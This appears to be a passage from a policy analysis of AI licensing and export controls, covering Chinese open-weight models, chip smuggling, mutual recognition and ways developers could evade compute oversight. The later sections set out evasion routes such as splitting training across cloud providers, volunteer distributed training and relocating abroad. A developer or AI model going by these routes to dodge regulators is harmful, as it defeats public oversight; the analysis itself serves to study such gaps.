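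### Chinese models in the American market

The 2026 federal framework leaves out open-weight models, including the strongest Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework would suit them poorly anyway, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese laboratories have less reason to seek. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

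Foreign developers can also benefit when the government restricts an American model. The day after Commerce cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders, according to Lawfare. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that such controls are hard to maintain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That somewhat overstates how good the substitute was, since CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

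*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring the same safety testing for Chinese models as for any others. CAISI has shown that this is practical by testing GLM-5.2 after its weights were published. It found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. But testing a model after its weights are published is too late to keep them private.

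A licensing law could still require approval before anyone hosts such a model for American customers. The host would apply, as an importer might, and one approval could cover every host that runs an identical file. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered a similar order in 2025. It would have let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered supply-chain restrictions and the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a license.

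*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Chinese companies' strategy as giving away the weights and selling the products around them, so hosting limits would affect their income. The limits would also raise costs for American startups that build on these companies' models, but would not affect a criminal who runs a downloaded copy at home.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of some closed models' weights. The rule excluded weights that a developer had published, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. A control on unpublished weights can keep an American company from sending them abroad, but it cannot restrict a model trained in China.

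Chips are a better candidate. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in one year. It also cites reports that smugglers brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024.

Smuggling on that scale matters because capable models need fewer chips than the thresholds suggest. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second (40% of the speed Aguirre assumes for an H100), training a model with 10^26 operations in 60 days would take about 48,000 chips, but Kimi K2.5 would have needed only about 2,800 in the same time. Chip controls can therefore slow the largest training runs and limit how many customers a developer can serve, but they probably cannot stop a determined country from building models on the scale of Kimi K2.5. Schiffer (2026) goes further in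 *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, saying that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

### Accepting another country's approval

Developers who do want a license would need several under Aguirre's plan, which would require approval in every country where people can use a system. If approval took three months and cost $5 million in each of 20 countries, Larkfield would pay $100 million and answer 20 sets of questions. Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the others' approvals. Aviation regulators already rely on much of one another's work, although European officials reviewed the 737 MAX themselves before letting it fly again.

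AI rules may differ too much for regulators to accept each other's findings yet. CSIS notes that California's failed SB 1047 put duties on compute providers and auditors, while the state's later law covers only developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and several US bills set a threshold ten times as high. Porter falls between these two thresholds, so a US agency might have no finding on it for Europeans to accept.

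Mutual recognition also encourages developers to apply wherever approval is easiest. Countries could discourage this by sharing test results and letting any of them suspend its acceptance of a particular approval. China's filing process would be a poor basis for recognition, since it mostly tests what a model says.

### Secret training, split training and moving abroad

A developer that owns its computers could train a model without telling anyone, but the largest runs would be hard to hide. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 48,000 chips draw about 67 megawatts, enough for a small city. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes using satellite and permit data to track large data centers' computing capacity and power use. A site with 2,800 chips would draw about 4 megawatts and look like many ordinary data centers.

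Satellites can show that a data center exists but not what it is computing. Reports from chip sellers and owners would help inspectors find out. If a company bought 60,000 chips but declared only enough work for 10,000, an inspector could ask what the rest were doing. Smuggled chips would be missing from these reports, and a dishonest owner could claim that chips used for training were running existing models for customers.

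Cloud providers can monitor customers who rent computers, but each sees only the part of a job that runs on its own machines. If providers had to report anyone who used more than 10^25 operations, a customer could divide a run of 10^26 among 12 providers and stay below the limit at each. An agency could catch this by lowering the limit and adding up the reports for each customer's ultimate owner, but it would then have to sort through many innocent customers. Shell companies would also make the owners harder to identify. The Commerce Department proposed reporting rules for cloud providers in 2024, but they never took effect.

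Howard suggested that thousands of volunteers could train a model together on their gaming computers, which no data center inspection would find. If each machine performed 2 × 10^13 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 580,000 machines 100 days. An agency would surely hear about an effort that large. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about 34,000 machines over the same period, which is more plausible, though slow home connections would make the real number higher.

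Howard concluded that effective control would require surveillance of every computer. For now that seems wrong, because an agency that monitors only the largest runs can ignore home computers and most businesses. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling 2.5-fold a year, the run that now needs 48,000 chips will need about 3,100 in three years and 500 in five. Finding so few chips would require far more intrusive inspections, so Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that licensing could gain "at most, a few years" fits these numbers fairly well.

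Larkfield could also move to a country without licensing and train Porter there. To sell to Americans, it would still need a license for release, and American cloud companies and payment processors could refuse to deal with it if it lacked one. Moving would help Larkfield much more if it planned to give the weights away, because it would then need no American customers.
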